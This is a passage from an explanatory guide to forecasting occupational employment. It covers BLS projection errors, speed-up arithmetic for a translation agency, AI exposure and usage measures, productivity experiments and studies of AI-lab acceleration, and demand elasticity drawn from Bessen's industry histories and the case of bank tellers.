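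Technology is only one cause of changes in staffing patterns, and BLS both underestimated and overestimated its effect. In 1984 it foresaw that word processors would reduce the need for typists but underestimated the decline. In 1988 it expected automation to hold down the number of machine operators, assemblers and laborers, and projected that the group would grow 1.1 percent by 2000. The group grew 13.6 percent, and Alpert and Auyer attribute the gap mainly to an overestimate of automation.

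A reasonably accurate projection for an occupation does not guarantee that the next one will be accurate. BLS projected that the number of travel agents would rise 46.5 percent between 1984 and 1995, and it rose 37.3 percent. In the next round that researchers evaluated, 1988–2000, BLS put travel agents among the 20 fastest-growing occupations because it expected business travel and incomes to grow. Both did, but travelers began to book their own trips online, and the number of travel agents fell.

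### Freezing the mix or extending its trend

If staffing patterns cause the largest errors, a forecaster might hold them fixed, extend their past trends or rely on analysts' judgment. BLS has used all three methods. When it made its 1990 projections in 1981, it had only one round of data from its new employer survey for most states, so it could not calculate trends. According to Bishop and Carter, it assumed in most cases that each industry's staffing pattern would not change.

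BLS's projections of job growth by occupation between 1978 and 1990 were poor. It projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28 percent of employment growth, but by 1989 they had accounted for 52 percent. It projected 34 percent for machine operators, laborers, farm laborers and service workers, who accounted for 9 percent. It also expected the number of managers to rise by a fifth, but the number rose by more than half.

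Bishop and Carter tried a simple alternative that used only figures available in 1980. For each of 12 broad occupational groups, they calculated how fast its share of employment had grown or shrunk between 1972 and 1980, and assumed that rate would continue until 1989. The average error was 6.5 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for BLS's projection and 13.6 percent for a model in which every group grows at the same rate. They concluded that forecasters should start by assuming stable trends rather than stable ratios, and then adjust if they have evidence of a change. BLS's record partly supports them, because its projections for the 1970s, which did extend past trends, were much more accurate than those for the 1980s.

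The size of the improvement may be overstated. The government had changed its occupational categories in the meantime, and Bishop and Carter used a household survey. BLS's employer survey shows no error for professional and technical jobs combined, although it confirms the errors for managers and for lower-skilled jobs. Bishop and Carter also tried a version that adjusted for unemployment, which they considered the better method in principle, and its average error was 8.4 percent. The simple version did better partly because high unemployment in 1980 exaggerated the shift toward white-collar work, and that shift then sped up.

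Extending the trend halved the error in one decade but gave the largest error of three methods in the next. Stekler and Thomas assumed that the share of each of nine major occupational groups would change as much between 1988 and 2000 as it had between 1976 and 1988. The dissimilarity index was 4.53 percent for this forecast, 3.12 percent for unchanged shares, and 2.12 percent for the BLS projection. The agency's trend forecast of 54 translators therefore isn't automatically safer than its fixed-ratio forecast of 60.

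Projections based on past trends worked well in the 1980s, but they missed the effect of a new machine. Bishop and Carter failed to project a slowdown in clerical job growth, which they attributed to the microcomputer. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so employment figures up to that year showed almost none of their effect.

### Occupations that were expected to lose jobs to AI

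In 2022 BLS published a study by Michael Handel of 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had listed as vulnerable to robots and AI. These occupations accounted for about a fifth of US jobs. Handel compared BLS's 2008–18 employment projections for them with actual employment.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
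| Laborers and freight, stock and material movers | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| Retail salespersons | +8.3% | +0.5% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The projection for the whole group was almost exact because large errors within it happened to cancel out. According to totals calculated from Handel's figures for the 26 occupations with complete data, BLS projected over 1.6 million jobs too many in 18 of them and over 1.6 million too few in the other eight.

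The weak economy also helped make the projected total accurate. BLS had expected all US employment to grow 10.1 percent in that decade, but it grew about 6.6 percent. The 27 occupations therefore did better relative to the rest of the economy than BLS expected, with 20.8 percent of all jobs in 2018 instead of the projected 20.2 percent. A backtest of their growth rate alone would have missed this.

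Most of the big declines had causes other than AI. BLS's analysts attributed the fall in telemarketing mainly to "do not call" registries and caller ID. They attributed most of the expected decline in programmers to offshoring, and Handel thinks offshoring mattered too much for the earlier fall to be credited to automation. The fall in programmers did not mean less software work, since the number of software engineers who write applications rose 83.4 percent over the same decade, against a projected 34.0 percent. Websites, an older technology than machine learning, took over much of the work of ticket agents.

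Translators are the most instructive case for the agency. Machine translation improved greatly between 2008 and 2018, and a forecaster who had known this in advance would probably have lowered the projection of 22.2 percent growth. The lower projection would have been less accurate, because the number of translators rose by almost half. It is unclear whether the same will hold for today's software, because Handel's employment figures end in 2019, before businesses had chatbots that could draft and revise text on request.

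BLS tended to understate declines, while some writers on automation overstated them. The best-known figure is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation, which many people have read as a forecast of job losses. Handel describes it in one place as the share of jobs susceptible to automation and elsewhere as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years.

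A job is susceptible to automation if machines could do the work, and it can stay susceptible for decades while employers find the machines too expensive or customers buy more of the product. Employment figures can test only the second reading, that susceptible jobs will disappear, and it fits them poorly. From 1999 to 2018, about 80 occupations each lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. Those losses totaled 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999, while total employment rose 17 percent.

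Frey and Osborne also argued that BLS's projections lag behind technology. Handel's figures support this for some occupations, such as journalists, whose numbers fell 28.3 percent instead of the projected 6.3 percent, but not for the group as a whole. The ten occupations that earlier computers had hardly affected, where the effects of AI and robots should therefore have been easiest to see, grew 13.9 percent, compared with the 8.7 percent BLS had projected.

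## Estimating how much AI changes output per worker

A forecaster who waits for a new technology to show up in employment figures will miss its effects in the first years, as Bishop and Carter did with the microcomputer. The forecaster can instead estimate how much the technology changes output per worker and use the new ratio in the forecast. For AI, this requires estimating the share of working time spent on tasks that the software speeds up and how much faster workers do those tasks. Published estimates of both differ widely, and many are for software that better versions have since replaced.

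### The rule for a partial speed-up

Take one unit of work, such as a thousand translated words, and call the time it takes today 1. Suppose software makes a share s of that time k times faster. The rest of the work still takes 1 − s, and the faster part now takes s/k:

new time per unit = (1 − s) + s/k

Output per worker grows by a factor of one divided by the new time, measured as a fraction of the old time. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors does little for a program if part of it has to run in sequence.

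Suppose the agency's translators spend 60 percent of their time drafting and looking up terms and 40 percent checking the text and answering clients' questions. New software makes drafting and looking up terms four times faster. The time per word falls to 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of its previous level, so each translator delivers about 909,000 words a year instead of 500,000. The agency then needs 33 translators for 30 million words, compared with 60 in the fixed-ratio forecast.

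If the next version makes drafting ten times faster, the time per unit is 0.46 and the agency needs 28 translators. Even if drafting took no time, the agency would need 24, because the other 40 percent of the work would remain. But if the software also took over most of the checking, so that 90 percent of the work became ten times faster, the time per unit would be 0.19 and the agency would need about 11.

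| Share of time sped up | 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| 80% | 36 | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| 90% | 33 | 20 | 11 | 6 |

*Translators needed for 30 million words a year*

For a tool that only doubles speed, the share of the work it speeds up and the speed itself matter about equally. The agency can get from 42 translators to 33 either by raising the share to 90 percent or by doubling the speed again. Once a tool is four times faster, the share matters more. For a forecast, whether the software has started to do the checking therefore matters more than whether it drafts in ten seconds or two.

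The share s is a share of time, not of tasks. If drafting, looking up terms and formatting are three of a translator's five tasks but take only 30 percent of the day, s is 0.3, not 0.6. New software can also add work. If the translators spend an extra tenth of the old time correcting the software's mistakes, the time per unit is 0.65 and the agency needs 39 people. A forecaster who adds the old 2 percent yearly trend to the new ratio may count part of the gain twice, since earlier software probably helped produce that trend.

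### Bottlenecks

The rule assumes that translators can spend the hours they save on drafting on checking instead. Suppose instead that 30 of the agency's 50 translators only draft, and the other 20 are certified translators who do all the work the software doesn't affect. For 30 million words, the agency needs 24 certified translators and, with software that makes drafting four times faster, nine drafters. The total is still 33, but the agency is short four certified translators and has 21 more drafters than it needs. Until it trains or hires those four, it can't deliver more than 25 million words, however fast drafting gets.

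Science may face a similar bottleneck if AI agents propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

A bottleneck like this limits output, but it can raise demand for the people who work at it. A laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test may need fewer people to read the literature and more technicians to run experiments. A forecast that gives only an average ratio for "scientists" would miss both changes.

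### Exposure scores

No published source gives s and k for translators, so forecasters have to estimate them from other sources. Many start with AI exposure scores, some of which also include how much people already use AI for a given kind of work. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released with the 2025–35 projections, combines five existing measures into four categories.

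| Measure | What it rates | Date of the AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten AI applications relate to the abilities a job needs, according to an online survey | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, according to experts and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same question, put to GPT-3.5 | 2023 |
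| Massenkoff and McCrory (Anthropic) | Which work tasks people use Claude for, with more weight on tasks they hand over completely | 2025 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Microsoft) | Which work activities people use Copilot for, and how well it does them | mostly 2024 |

BLS converts each occupation's score on each measure to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then gives each occupation a pair of numbers, its median rank on the three theoretical measures and its median rank on the two measures of use. If translators ranked above 96, 90 and 70 percent of occupations on the theoretical measures and above 80 and 60 percent on the measures of use, their pair would be 0.90 and 0.70. A clustering algorithm groups occupations with similar pairs into the categories low, moderate, high and very high. For the 75 of 831 occupations that at least one measure didn't cover,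 BLS predicted the missing ranks from the other measures and the occupation's major group.

BLS warns that the categories don't forecast jobs, productivity, wages or adoption. They are based on percentile ranks, which record only the order of occupations. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, every rank and category would stay the same. A student can use the categories to compare translation with nursing, but not to estimate how much faster a translator will work.

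The scores behind the ranks are closer to what a forecaster needs, but they still fall short. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could cut its time by at least half, so k is at least 2 but could be 20. If translators spent 60 percent of their time on exposed tasks, the agency would need between 24 and 42 of them. The five measures also treat tasks as independent, so they leave out bottlenecks. The three theoretical measures are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, when it could draft a text but do little work on its own.

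### Usage data

Records of what people ask AI to do avoid some of this guesswork. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) started with about 3.2 million chats between the public and ChatGPT and kept the 1.7 million that were in English and not duplicates. A language model judged 47 percent of those to be related to work. The researchers then matched each chat to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation.

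Relative to their size, finance, computing and the arts used AI the most, and legal services used it the least of any white-collar field. Anthropic's researchers had found the same about lawyers in their own data. The two sources differ on the share of each occupation's tasks that involve AI. Anthropic's researchers estimated that people used AI for at least three quarters of the tasks in 4 percent of occupations, compared with 0.4 percent of occupations in the ChatGPT data.

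Both figures depend on how chats are matched to tasks, and the matching can be wrong. O*NET lists translation among the tasks of protective services, the group that includes police officers, so the index recorded more AI use in policing when people asked ChatGPT to translate something. It is also impossible to tell from a chat log who is typing. A request to translate a letter could come from a professional translator, someone who would otherwise have hired one, or someone who would have done without. These cases have different implications for the agency, but they look the same in the log.

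Somerstep and colleagues also tested how well AI could do the tasks. They gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 nearly 5,000 invented office assignments from nine occupations. It usually followed the right sequence of steps, scoring 4.08 out of 5 on average, but got only about 60 percent of the necessary software commands right. With a simulated colleague, it completed more of the work but its commands were less accurate. The test's design is odd because Kimi also wrote the assignments and simulated both the software and the colleague. By late 2026, Kimi K2.5 was also no longer among the best models.

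Earlier tests, run on models that are now old, gave answers even further apart. In GDPval, a 2025 set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, AI beat human experts more than half the time in some occupations. In another 2025 test, AI agents completed fewer than 3 percent of a set of complex projects collected from freelancers. The two results may be compatible, because an agent that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will get all of a ten-step project right about 3 percent of the time. But a forecaster would expect translators to be mostly redundant based on the first result and almost unaffected based on the second.

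### Experiments with customer support staff and programmers

Workplace experiments measure output per worker directly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it over the same period. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

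An increase of 15 percent would reduce the agency's need from 60 translators to about 52. But the figure comes from one company that used an early AI assistant and employed many beginners. If the same software barely sped up experienced translators, the agency's gain would depend on how many beginners it employs.

Peng and colleagues (2023) tested programmers in a more artificial setting. They asked 95 freelancers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56 percent. Because the sample was small, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 percent. With a 56 percent saving, a programmer who spends a third of the week on work like this would produce about 23 percent more in total, by the rule for partial speed-ups.

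Two years later an experiment with better tools found the opposite. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks from those projects. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

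The two results need not conflict, because writing a small program from scratch is different from changing a large one you know well. The finding also went out of date quickly. METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and described the new data in a progress report the following February (METR 2026). Programmers who had taken part before now finished 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown. Many participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the experiment likely understated the gain, and METR decided to redesign it.

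As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group. A translation agency that wants its own estimate should time its translators on ordinary jobs now, while some still work without AI.

### Company figures

AI companies use their own tools more heavily than anyone else and publish figures on the results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Newsroom Test's *AI is already building AI* (2026). In its filing to go public, the company put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The two figures use different baselines, so they don't show a further fivefold rise.

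Under the rule for partial speed-ups, an engineer who spent half the week on meetings, design and testing could produce only twice as much code even if AI made coding instant, as long as each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work. Kwa, a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree, made this kind of argument about Anthropic's figures for the second quarter. For code to rise 45-fold under that condition, engineers would have had to spend at least 98 percent of their time on the work that AI sped up, which nobody does. So engineers must now be writing a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered with before, or spending much less time on each piece of it. Lines of code therefore measure different work in 2026 than they did in 2024, and the agency's word count will change in the same way once software does the drafting.

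METR tried to measure something closer to real output, the pace at which Anthropic improves its models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration.

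The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers can't check it. The team and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

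If research doubled in speed, the researchers themselves must have become much faster than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on better algorithms, which let a company do more with the same computing power. If the two had been contributing equally to progress, doubling the overall rate of progress through algorithms alone would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, puts the likely range at two to three times.

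Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed would not double the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

progress in algorithms = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling progress requires four times the labor, and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten times. This guess is far from certain. If experiments strictly limited progress, no speed-up of researchers could have doubled it, and if labor mattered more than computing power, a smaller speed-up would have been enough.

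| Speed-up at Anthropic, 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | more than 45 times |
| Employees' informal estimates of how much faster AI makes them | about 12 times |
| Cotra's estimate of how much faster researchers work | about 10 times |
| Code per engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement | about 2 times |

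Cotra notes that the employees' estimate is close to the calculated one. This agreement is weak support, since people are bad at estimating their own speed. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized a similar staff survey for its small sample, vague questions and framing.

A labor forecaster needs the figure that matches what customers buy. For the agency, that would be translations that clients accept, so METR's estimate is the closest equivalent and the code count is the furthest.

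### Why estimates disagree and go out of date

Google reached a different conclusion about its own research in the same month. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) said that AI had automated some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but it found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

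The difference between the companies may be real. Anthropic could have automated more of its research, or Google's researchers could be waiting longer for experiments. The evidence also differs in quality, because METR is an outside evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data, while Google assessed itself with its own index. Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but this one makes it hard to assume that October's finding about Google will last.

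Experts also underestimated the pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four measures of AI ability and found that progress on three had sped up since 2023. Models that reason step by step before answering were improving two to three times faster than those that don't. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

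An estimate of k or s therefore needs a date, and a five-year forecast needs an assumption about how both will change. If the agency finds this year that software quadruples the speed of work that took 60 percent of its translators' time, managers who plan for 33 translators in five years are assuming that the software will not improve. If the software also quadruples the speed of half the remaining work by then, s rises to 80 percent and the agency needs 24.

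### Official productivity statistics

National productivity statistics reflect bottlenecks, mistakes and half-used software, but they average all industries together. BLS put growth in output per hour at 2.1 percent for the year to the third quarter of 2026. If workers spent a tenth of their hours on tasks that AI made twice as fast, the rule gives a time per unit of 0.95 and a one-time gain of about 5 percent. Spread over three years, that is 1.7 percent a year, which would leave only about 0.4 percentage points of growth for every other source of improvement. AI's effect so far is therefore probably smaller, unless other productivity growth has nearly stopped.

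We can't tell from the statistics how much smaller. Growth of 2.1 percent is only 0.4 points above the rate that BLS assumed for the decade to 2034, and quarterly figures swing by far more than that. Even a clear rise would not show which occupations caused it. *Position* (Lee, 2026), an overview of the field, points out that government statistics also arrive late, contain little detail on tasks, and often rely on surveys that fewer people answer each year.

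### From what AI can do to what people use it for

Software raises output only when people use it. If a share a of the suitable work goes through the software, the rule becomes:

new time per unit = 1 − a × s × (1 − 1/k)

With the agency's figures, s × (1 − 1/k) is 0.45. The agency needs 51 translators if they use the software for a third of the suitable work, 42 if they use it for two thirds, and 33 if they use it for all of it. Surveys often count how many organizations use AI at all, rather than how much of the suitable work they use it for. Somerstep and colleagues cite a finding that 78 percent of organizations used AI in 2024, but a company where one marketing employee uses AI counts the same in that figure as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

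The case for slow adoption rests mainly on how companies work. Lee lists the factors as costs, missing data, rules, managers' beliefs, workers' attitudes and the quality that customers expect. The largest gains may require a company to reorganize its work, which takes longer than buying software. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. BLS makes a similar argument from its own record, using self-driving trucks as an example.

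Somerstep and colleagues found that people used AI for fewer tasks than it could do correctly. But their chat logs come from volunteers with free access to ChatGPT, some of whom used models as old as GPT-3.5, and don't cover the software that companies build into their own systems. For these reasons, the logs are poor evidence of how much a company uses AI in late 2026.

One argument for fast adoption is that most office workers already have everything they need to use AI. A translator can open a chat window without needing a new building or an employer's permission. Some workers do so without telling anyone, so surveys tend to understate AI use. Spending on AI has also grown much faster than the use of electric motors did. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold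 in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

A few heavy users, such as programmers, could account for much of the growth in revenue, so it doesn't show how many more occupations are using AI. The growth has also been uneven. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Still, the evidence for fast adoption is more recent and more direct than the evidence from electric motors, at least for work that people do on a computer. Adoption is likely to be slower where someone has to take legal responsibility for the result. The same agency might use software for nearly all of its product manuals within a year but for few of its court documents even after five years.

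Lee notes that companies adopt AI first where they expect it to help most, so the gains of early users will probably overstate what later ones get. Adoption also depends partly on the shortage or surplus of workers that the forecast is supposed to predict. An agency that can't find enough translators, for example, has more reason to buy software than one with many applicants.

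## Estimating how demand responds to lower costs

Once software makes drafting four times faster, the agency needs 33 translators instead of 60 if it still has 30 million words to translate. But faster work also makes each translation cheaper to produce. If the agency lowers its price, clients may order more, and the number of translators it needs then depends on how much more they order.

### From faster work to more or fewer jobs

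The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. If a 1 percent price cut leads people to buy 0.5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5. Salt has a low elasticity because few people use more of it when it gets cheaper.

The price of a product usually falls by a smaller percentage than the time needed to make it, because workers' pay is only part of the cost and the firm may keep some of the saving. The share of the cost that goes to workers' pay is the labor share, s, and the share of the saving that reaches customers as a lower price is the pass-through, p.

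Suppose output per worker rises by a small percentage g while wages stay the same. The labor needed for each unit falls by about g percent, so the cost of a unit falls by s × g. The price falls by p × s × g, and customers buy e × p × s × g more. Growth in jobs is roughly growth in output minus growth in output per worker, which gives

growth in jobs ≈ (e × p × s − 1) × g

Jobs grow only if e × p × s is greater than 1, where e is the elasticity of demand, p is the share of savings passed on to customers, and s is the share of the price that goes to workers' pay. If translators' pay makes up 80 percent of an agency's price and the agency passes on every saving, the elasticity has to exceed 1.25. If it passes on half, the elasticity has to exceed 2.5.

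Economists often use a simpler rule, that jobs grow when the elasticity is above 1. James Bessen derives it in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) by assuming that the price equals the wage divided by output per worker. This means that labor is the only cost and competition makes firms pass on every saving, so p and s are both 1. The rule is too optimistic for most firms, because they also pay for rent and materials.

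In either version, g affects only the size of the change in jobs. If demand is elastic enough for jobs to grow, better AI makes them grow faster.

### The agency's orders at a lower price

The formula adds growth rates, so it works well only for modest gains, such as the 15 to 30 percent that most experiments in real workplaces find, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A translator who needs 55 percent of the old time per word produces 82 percent more per hour, so the agency has to do the full calculation.

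Suppose the agency passes on the whole saving and the software is free. The new price is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64 of the old one, a fall of 36 percent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, orders grow by a factor of 0.64 to the power −e:

translators = 60 × 0.55 × 0.64⁻ᵉ = 33 × 0.64⁻ᵉ

| Elasticity | Words ordered, full pass-through | Translators, full pass-through | Translators, half pass-through |
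|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 33 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 million | 41 | 36 |
| 1 | 46.9 million | 52 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 58.6 million | 64 | 44 |

With full pass-through, the agency needs the 60 translators of the fixed-ratio forecast if the elasticity is about 1.34. This is higher than the formula's 1.25 because pay falls from 80 to 69 percent of the price as translators get faster, so each further gain lowers the price by less. With half pass-through, the break-even elasticity is about 3. Since the agency expected orders to grow anyway, an elasticity of 0.93 with full pass-through is enough to keep today's 50 translators.

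If software cost the agency five cents for every dollar it used to charge, the agency's price would fall by 31 percent. At a demand elasticity of 1, the agency would then need 48 translators instead of 52.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) has the best long record of how demand responds to productivity, with a century or more of data on three US industries. Bessen measured output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel and numbers of vehicles, added net imports, and divided by the population to get consumption per person. He then estimated how strongly consumption responded as output per hour rose.

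| Industry | Growth in output per hour | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% a year, 1820–1995 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% a year, 1860–1982 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 1.4% a year, 1910–2007 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more people. Later, productivity grew faster than consumption. The number of weavers of cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. The number of production workers in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

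Bessen's explanation is that people put cloth to many uses and value some more than others. In this account, the typical adult in the early nineteenth century owned one set of clothes. As prices fell, more people could afford a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so further price drops increased demand only a little.

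In the mathematical version, each use has a value, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price, so demand at a given price is the part of the distribution of values above it. For several common distributions, the elasticity is above 1 when the price is high enough and below 1 when it is low enough, so an industry whose product starts out expensive and keeps getting cheaper first gains jobs and then loses them. Bessen used a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and it fitted consumption in all three industries closely.

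A close fit to three smooth curves is weaker evidence than it looks. When Bessen replaced output per hour with the calendar year in a simpler version of the model, he got very similar predictions for textiles and steel. He takes this as a sign that the predictions are reliable, but it means that anything that changed steadily over the century, such as the growth of cities, would have fitted about as well. He has a good argument that prices mattered more than incomes. Between 1810 and 2011, income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the price fell about a thousandfold.

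Foreign competition also eliminated jobs. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to productivity growing faster than demand, and 80 percent of those lost in steel. After 1995 the share in textiles was only about a third, because the US clothing makers who had bought the cloth were losing business to foreign competitors.

In textiles and steel, prices relative to wages fell roughly in proportion to the rise in output per hour, presumably because the mills' suppliers were becoming more efficient too. This made p × s close to 1, so jobs grew whenever the elasticity was above 1. A translation agency whose rent and sales costs stay the same would need a higher elasticity for jobs to grow.

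Bessen also tested the idea on computers. He expected demand for services to be less satiated than demand for manufactured goods, so computers should have been better for jobs outside manufacturing. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and job growth of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. When he controlled for other fixed differences between industries, the effect was still worse in manufacturing, but it was negative in both groups. The test supports his prediction about which group would do better, but it gives little reason to think that computers added jobs in services.

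### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015), using Bessen's research, reports that the number of US tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though banks quadrupled the number of cash machines between 1995 and 2010. The machines made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Two thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93 percent of the original number, so the new branches roughly offset the drop in tellers per branch. Tellers also began selling loans and credit cards.

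Cheaper branches were only part of the reason for the expansion. Many states also relaxed their limits on opening branches in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015). A forecaster who credited the whole expansion to lower costs would overestimate the elasticity. Autor warns against treating the case as typical, and tellers were a shrinking share of all workers even while their numbers were growing.

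The number of tellers fell after 2010. Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a smaller decline of nearly 30 percent since 2010, with more than 340,000 jobs left. Both attribute the decline to digital banking, as does the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers who could deposit a check by phone had little reason to visit a branch, and the number of branches per person has fallen nearly 30 percent since its 2009 peak.

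No elasticity estimated in 2005 could have predicted this, because customers were responding to a new substitute for branch visits rather than to their price. The agency's clients also have a substitute, since they can paste a manual into a chatbot themselves. If the agency lost a third of its words that way, it would need 43 translators instead of 64, even with an elasticity of 1.5 among the remaining clients.

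### Estimating the elasticity for an occupation

An occupation may account for only a small part of the cost of the product customers buy. If a translator's fee is 10 percent of what it costs to publish a foreign novel, halving the fee lowers the publisher's cost by 5 percent. Even if readers responded strongly to prices, publishers would need few extra translators. The forecaster therefore has to identify the product, then find the occupation's share of its cost, then estimate how buyers respond to its price.

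The most reliable evidence comes from a price change that has nothing to do with demand. The agency could cut its price by 5 percent for half its clients, chosen at random. If their orders then grew 4 percentage points more than the other clients' orders, the elasticity would be about 0.8. Ordinary records of prices and sales are much harder to interpret. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a 1 percent higher price for an AI model goes with developers processing either 0.12 percent less text per request or 0.19 percent more, depending on the statistical method. Developers send their most complex work to the most capable models, and the estimates do not reliably separate the effect of price from the effect of quality.

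**Unmet demand.** Where price records are missing, a forecaster can ask who would buy more at a lower price. Autor contrasts food with health care. As farms became more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food, and agriculture's share of US workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Better medical technology, however, has led people to spend a growing share of their income on health. Software may resemble health care, because many small firms want programs that nobody will write for them at today's prices. But *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether demand for software will rise by a larger proportion than its price falls. The number of US translators rose by almost half between 2008 and 2018, while machine translation improved. Unmet demand may explain this increase, but so could growing trade and migration.

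**Regulation.** Rules can keep demand from growing, as limits on bank branches once did, or keep a price from falling. Most US jurisdictions still require a person to certify a court reporter's transcript, however good the software is.

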